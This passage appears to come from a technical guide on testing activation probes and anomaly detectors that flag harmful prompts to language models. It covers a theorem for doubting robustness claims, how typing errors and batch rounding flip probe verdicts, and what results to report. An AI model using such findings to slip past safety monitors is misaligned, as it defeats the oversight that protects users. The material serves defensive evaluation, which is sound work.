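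d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is correct too.

As an example, suppose the images lie on a line, with a picture of a cat at 0 and ε = 2. The detector outputs "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5, rejects everything else up to a distance of 2 from the original, and outputs "dog" beyond that. For an altered image at 0.9, the classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.9 and can find only "cat". For an altered image at 1.5, which is further than ε/2 from the original, it searches from 0.5 to 2.5 and may find "dog".

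The classifier is slow because its search would need 2³⁰⁷² checks to try just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, limits the robustness of current classifiers. A detector that implies a far more robust classifier than any known one therefore deserves suspicion.

Tramèr compared the claims for 14 published image detectors with the best robust classifiers of the time. Twelve of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than these, though none of the papers reported such an advance. For example, one detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of size up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that were not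 designed to evade the detector, and later attacks broke several of the detectors. The theorem alone does not refute any of the claims, since a slow search might conceivably provide robustness that fast classifiers lack.

### Distance between prompts

The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of character edits between two prompts. A harmfulness probe and an anomaly score together fit the theorem's definition of a detector, with the probe supplying the label and the anomaly score the rejection. If such a pair were robust to any 20 edits, one could build a slow harmfulness classifier that was robust to any 10 edits without rejecting any prompts.

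But few defenders would want to make that claim. Changing one word can turn a harmless question about ending a computer process into a harmful one about a person, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A limit on edits would therefore include prompts that should be classified differently and exclude most jailbreaks. Researchers have no agreed measure of distance between prompts that reflects meaning, and no long record of robust prompt classifiers to compare new claims with. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues more broadly that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for image classifiers.

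The proof also fails for some natural measures of a change's size, because they violate the triangle inequality. Tramèr's example is a patch, a block of altered pixels whose size is the number of pixels it covers. One small patch can change the top left corner of an image and another can change the bottom right, but a single patch that made both changes would have to cover the whole image. Counting rewrites by a language model could fail in the same way, since two rewrites may produce a prompt that no single rewrite would.

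Part of the method still applies. A tester can ask what else would have to be true if a reported result were correct, and whether anyone has observed it.

### Typing errors as a control

An attack search changes a prompt's text, and even accidental changes can move a probe's score. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe on 29 datasets to recognise malicious messages from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of the user's message. They added an average of 3.3 small typing errors to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word. At a 1% false positive rate, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

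If an optimised attack that changed a few characters had caused the same drop, a tester might have credited the optimisation. The right comparison is an equal number of random errors in the same positions. Typing errors can also affect the model's answers. In 294 comparisons on harmful requests, they moved the response towards compliance 15 times and towards refusal 12 times.

The probe was vulnerable mainly because it read a single position near the errors. A typing error rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points of recall. But when David and colleagues put an error in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while one that learned how much weight to give each token lost 3.8.

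David and colleagues also tried adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message. They read the activation at the end of this text, then removed the text before the model replied. With this change, typing errors reduced recall only from 99.3% to 98.7%. All the probe results come from one model. They did not test anomaly scores, but these may also react strongly to small edits, since replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the last activation by 26°, about three-quarters of the average angle between two different prompts.

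### Rounding errors as a control

The same prompt can also produce different activations on different runs. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often a change in batch size or numerical precision reversed a probe's classification in three models.

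| Activation read | All verdicts reversed | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely affected a probe that read the prompt. During generation, rounding sometimes changed the model's next word, so the probe then read different text. Most of the resulting verdict reversals did not show up in overall accuracy because they went about equally often in each direction. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points.

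Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, not harmful requests, and inputs near a probe's threshold were the most likely to cross it. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses a threshold leaves its inputs close to that threshold, so it may succeed in the test and fail on a production server, or the reverse. A tester should therefore rerun the final prompts with the batch sizes and precision used in production. Detectors based on nearest neighbours, such as MTK, need this check even more, because in the common bfloat16 number format, changing only the batch size altered some activations' ten nearest neighbours.

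### What to report

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outside researchers broke more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks, and predicts fewer such checks for language models because the attacks cost so much to run. Readers will therefore often depend on the original test.

The most useful result is a count of every combination of outcomes. These invented counts fit the earlier example with 72 harmful answers and 76 flagged prompts:

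| | Both flag | Only probe flags | Only anomaly score flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 20 | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| No harmful answer | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

If the defender acts on an alarm from either detector, the joint success rate is 17%. If the defender requires both alarms, it is 25 + 10 + 17 = 52%. The probe alone would have missed 27 of the harmful answers in the table. But an attacker with no anomaly score to evade would have searched differently, so that number is not the success rate against a defence with only a probe. Measuring the benefit of the second detector requires a separate attack on the probe alone.

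Along with these counts, a report on a pair of detectors should give:

- the rule for combining the detectors, both thresholds, the harmless data that set them, and the pair's false positive rate on other harmless data
- the definition of a harmful answer, and how often the judge agreed with people on a sample that includes attacked prompts
- what the attacker knew, the number of attempts per request, the number of search steps, and the results for every weight tried
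- the results with each condition removed, and on a version of the problem with a known solution
- the final scores of failed attempts, and whether the loss was still falling
- the joint success rates of ordinary jailbreaks and of random edits, for comparison with the optimised attack
- the share of successful prompts that still succeed under production settings
- a confidence interval (7 successes in 100 attempts give roughly 3% to 14%), with a reminder that it covers only the attack tested
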